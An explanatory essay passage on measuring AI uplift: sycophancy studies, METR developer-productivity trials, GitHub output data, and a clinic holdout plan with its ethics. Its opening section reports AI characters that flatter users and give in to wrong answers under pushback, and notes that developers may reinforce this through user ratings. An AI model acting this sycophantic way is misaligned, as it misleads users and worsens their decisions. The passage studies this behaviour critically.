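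However, people don't always prefer more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four characters and had about 400 people either debate policy or get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the character told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering character.

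Participants found the accurate character less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate the flattering ones significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with people a lot. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either. With about 50 writers per character and an AI as the only grader, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the ratings show that people can prefer a less accurate assistant without any visible improvement in their work.

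### More output

Counting output can also mislead. Suppose a radiology department reads 100 scans a day and gets 95 right. With an AI it reads 150 a day and gets 135 right. Output has risen by half, but mistakes have tripled from 5 a day to 15. Whether that is an improvement depends on what would have happened to the 50 extra patients if they had waited, but a department that counts only scans won't notice the extra mistakes.

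Software provides the best data on how much extra output becomes something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

The tools ranged from simple autocomplete to agents that work on their own. With all of them together, commits (batches of changes that programmers save) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by 30%. A company that counted commits would therefore see an increase six times as large as one that counted releases.

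Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown in most since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

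A 30% rise in releases is still a sizeable gain, so the study is evidence that some measures exaggerate the benefit, not that the tools do harm. Even this gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt a tool, and someone who adopts one at the start of a big project would have produced more code anyway. Matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The researchers also had to judge quality indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

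### Developers who believed they were faster

The clearest evidence against relying on people's own impressions comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

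The researchers measured how long tasks took instead of counting lines of code or completed tasks, because AI can inflate those counts by writing longer code or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. For the same reason, the programmers had to define each task before they learned whether they could use AI on it.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
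| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

In one study, a task that would take programmers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. They mistook a slowdown for a speedup even though each of them had worked both with and without AI. Nobody did the same task twice, so they had to compare each task with their own guess of how long it would have taken without AI. The work may also have felt faster because it took less effort.

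The trial measured time, not decision quality. Someone who worked more slowly with AI may also have written better code or more thorough tests. Other programmers usually reviewed the code before it became part of the project, which kept out most poor work but didn't show whether the work was better with or without AI. So the trial is not evidence that AI led to worse decisions, but it does show that people can sincerely report a benefit from AI when it measurably slowed them down.

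The result applies to a narrow group. With only 16 people, the confidence interval begins just above zero. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, so the AI had less to contribute. Becker and colleagues stress that the tools might help in other settings and that later models might help even in this one.

### When people refuse to work without AI

To find out whether later tools helped, METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI slowed the programmers down.

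METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. The pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

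Suppose programmers submit only half of their tasks for testing, and AI reduces the time those tasks take by 4%. The overall effect also depends on the untested half.

| Effect on submitted tasks | Effect on withheld tasks | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| −4% | −40% | −22% |
| −4% | −4% | −4% |
| −4% | +20% | +8% |

METR thinks the top row is closest to the truth because people held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which would mean the trial misses part of the benefit. But this reasoning relies on people's expectations of a benefit, and such expectations were wrong in the first trial. If people overrate AI most on the tasks they refuse to do without it, the trial misses harm that AI does on those tasks.

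People may also be reluctant to give up a tool for reasons other than speed. They may find the work more pleasant with AI, or they may have lost some of their skill at working without it. METR's view is still more plausible for programming, since the tools had improved a great deal within the year. But that view rests on interviews and judgement, because the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

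The measured time also became harder to interpret. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote differed between the two conditions.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, experiments with set tasks, and random assignment of people rather than tasks. Assigning each person to work either always or never with AI would prevent participants from holding back particular tasks, but even more people may refuse to join.

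### Estimates without a control group

METR has also tried easier methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. A February 2026 note covers 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, a coding agent (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and these estimates were roughly 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. The unaided times are a model's guesses, and people may have given the agent many tasks that they would never have done by hand.

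Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. This gap could arise if AI speeds up unimportant work. For example, a researcher may build an elaborate display of her data because it now takes an hour instead of a week, although her project hardly needs it.

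Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, infers that coding agents at least double what an Anthropic researcher achieves, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

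Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Kwa describes his conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

All three estimates show larger gains than the randomised trials, and the tools may have improved enough to explain the difference. But each estimate relies on a guess, a memory or an assumption about how people would have done without the tool, so none would reliably show that a tool was doing harm.

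### Who has reason to measure

The people who could most easily run a comparison often have little to gain from it. Developers quickly notice when users leave, but not when users stay and make bad decisions. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have few incentives to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to come back. Developers may also unintentionally make the problem worse if they train models on users' ratings. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author of the study, told Stanford University (2026) that sycophancy is "a safety issue" that needs regulation and oversight.

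A hospital manager who chose an AI system has reasons not to test whether it helps. A trial takes money and staff time now, and its result may show that she made an expensive mistake. Patients bear most of the harm from not measuring, but they don't know what their doctor would have decided without the AI and can't organise a trial themselves.

Competition gives companies little reason to run these trials, because anyone can use the published results. METR paid the programmers in its first study $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 in total. That is little compared with what the software industry spends on AI tools, but a small company that ran such a trial alone would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would share the benefit.

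Organisations that pay for mistakes, such as malpractice insurers and health services that pay to treat missed illnesses, have better reasons to measure whether AI assistance helps. Suppliers also have a reason when they expect a good result, but they can choose a weak control condition or an outcome that favours their product. A buyer can protect itself by requiring a comparison on its own cases in the contract, and by having someone other than the supplier choose the outcome and analyse the data.

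### A minimum monitoring plan

A clinic can detect serious harm without a large research programme, but it needs some cases handled without the AI, an outcome chosen beforehand, separate results for different kinds of case, and a rule for what to do if the results are bad.

Suppose the clinic handles 10,000 cases a year, and its software withholds the AI from a random 5% of them. After a year, it can compare 500 unaided decisions with 9,500 assisted ones. If accuracy is about 85% and the cases are independent, the 95% interval for uplift is the estimate plus or minus about 3 points. That is usually enough to distinguish an uplift of +5 points from −5, but not from +3. A smaller clinic would have to use a larger holdout, wait longer or pool its results with others.

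The software should choose the holdout cases. If doctors can decide which cases to do without AI, the clinic will have the same problem as METR's second experiment. The clinic should also keep every selected case in the comparison, even if a doctor overrides the holdout and uses the AI. A few doctors who never use the AI would show whether lost skill among the others is inflating the measured uplift.

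Before it sees any results, the clinic should write down what counts as a right decision and when it will check. It might use the diagnosis that specialists who don't know which cases had AI agree on three months later. It should also count missed illnesses and false alarms separately and record time, but it should not replace the main outcome with any of these once it has seen the results. In settings such as bail, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, the evaluator would have to compare the two groups' observable errors, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do.

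The clinic should also name a few types of case in advance, such as children, patients who speak another language, and rare conditions. If it searched many groups afterwards, it would probably find some apparent effects by chance.

Small groups need a larger percentage of their cases held out. If children make up 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, a 5% holdout includes only 100 of them, and the interval for their uplift extends about 7 points on either side. Withholding the AI from 20% of children's cases would reduce that to about 4 points.

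Finally, the clinic needs a rule for withdrawing the AI, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once people are used to the tool. An example would be:

- Every three months, switch the AI off if the 99% interval for uplift lies entirely below zero.
- Switch it off for any of the named groups that meets the same condition.
- After a year, withdraw it unless the estimated uplift is at least 1 point, or whatever gain would justify its price.

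The interval is set at 99% because the clinic checks the results repeatedly. With the usual 95% interval, an AI with no effect would have roughly a 13% chance of seeming to help or harm at least once in four quarterly checks. A clinic that fears harm more than false alarms could choose a lower confidence level. Somebody who didn't buy the AI should apply the rule, and the clinic should restart the checks whenever the supplier changes the model.

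### Whether it is ethical to withhold a helpful tool

The main objection to a holdout is that some patients go without a tool that could help them. If the AI raises accuracy by 5 points, a 5% holdout causes about 25 more wrong diagnoses a year among the clinic's 10,000 cases. Those patients gain nothing from the comparison, and most will never know it took place.

The usual reply is that nobody knows beforehand whether the tool helps. If it lowers accuracy by 5 points instead, the patients in the holdout are better off because they are diagnosed without it. Without a holdout, the clinic would make 500 extra wrong diagnoses every year and not notice. With a holdout, it would make 475 in the first year and then withdraw the AI.

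How likely does harm have to be to justify the holdout? Suppose the AI's effect is either +5 or −5 points, the clinic would otherwise use it for two years, and a year's holdout would reveal the truth. The holdout costs 25 right diagnoses if the AI helps and saves 25 + 500 = 525 if it does harm. With p as the probability of harm, the holdout is worthwhile on average if

525p > 25(1 − p)

which means p above about 4.5%. If the clinic expected to use the AI for longer, an even smaller risk would be enough.

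This reply is convincing for a new tool, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. Once good trials have shown that an AI helps with the same kind of patients and doctors, the probability of harm may fall below the threshold, and the clinic should shrink or end the holdout. A major update to the AI or a change in the clinic's patients would be a reason to start another.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad and adds up gains and losses across different people. Someone who thinks that a doctor owes each patient the best available care won't accept that 25 patients may suffer for the benefit of 500 others. But that duty rules out a holdout only if the doctor has good reason to believe that AI-assisted care is better than the usual treatment.

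Consent is a separate issue. A clinic can tell patients that it uses the AI in most cases and compares the results, and let them opt out of the comparison. This respects their wishes but weakens the evidence somewhat, since patients who opt out may differ from the rest. The clinic should be equally open if it uses the AI for everyone, because nobody knows how the AI affects those patients either.

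Some tools, such as an alarm for fatal drug combinations, prevent harm so serious and obvious that even a short holdout would be wrong. The clinic can still test such a tool on old cases with known outcomes, where a mistake harms nobody. It can also compare two ways of presenting the warning to learn which one doctors use better, while every patient stays protected.
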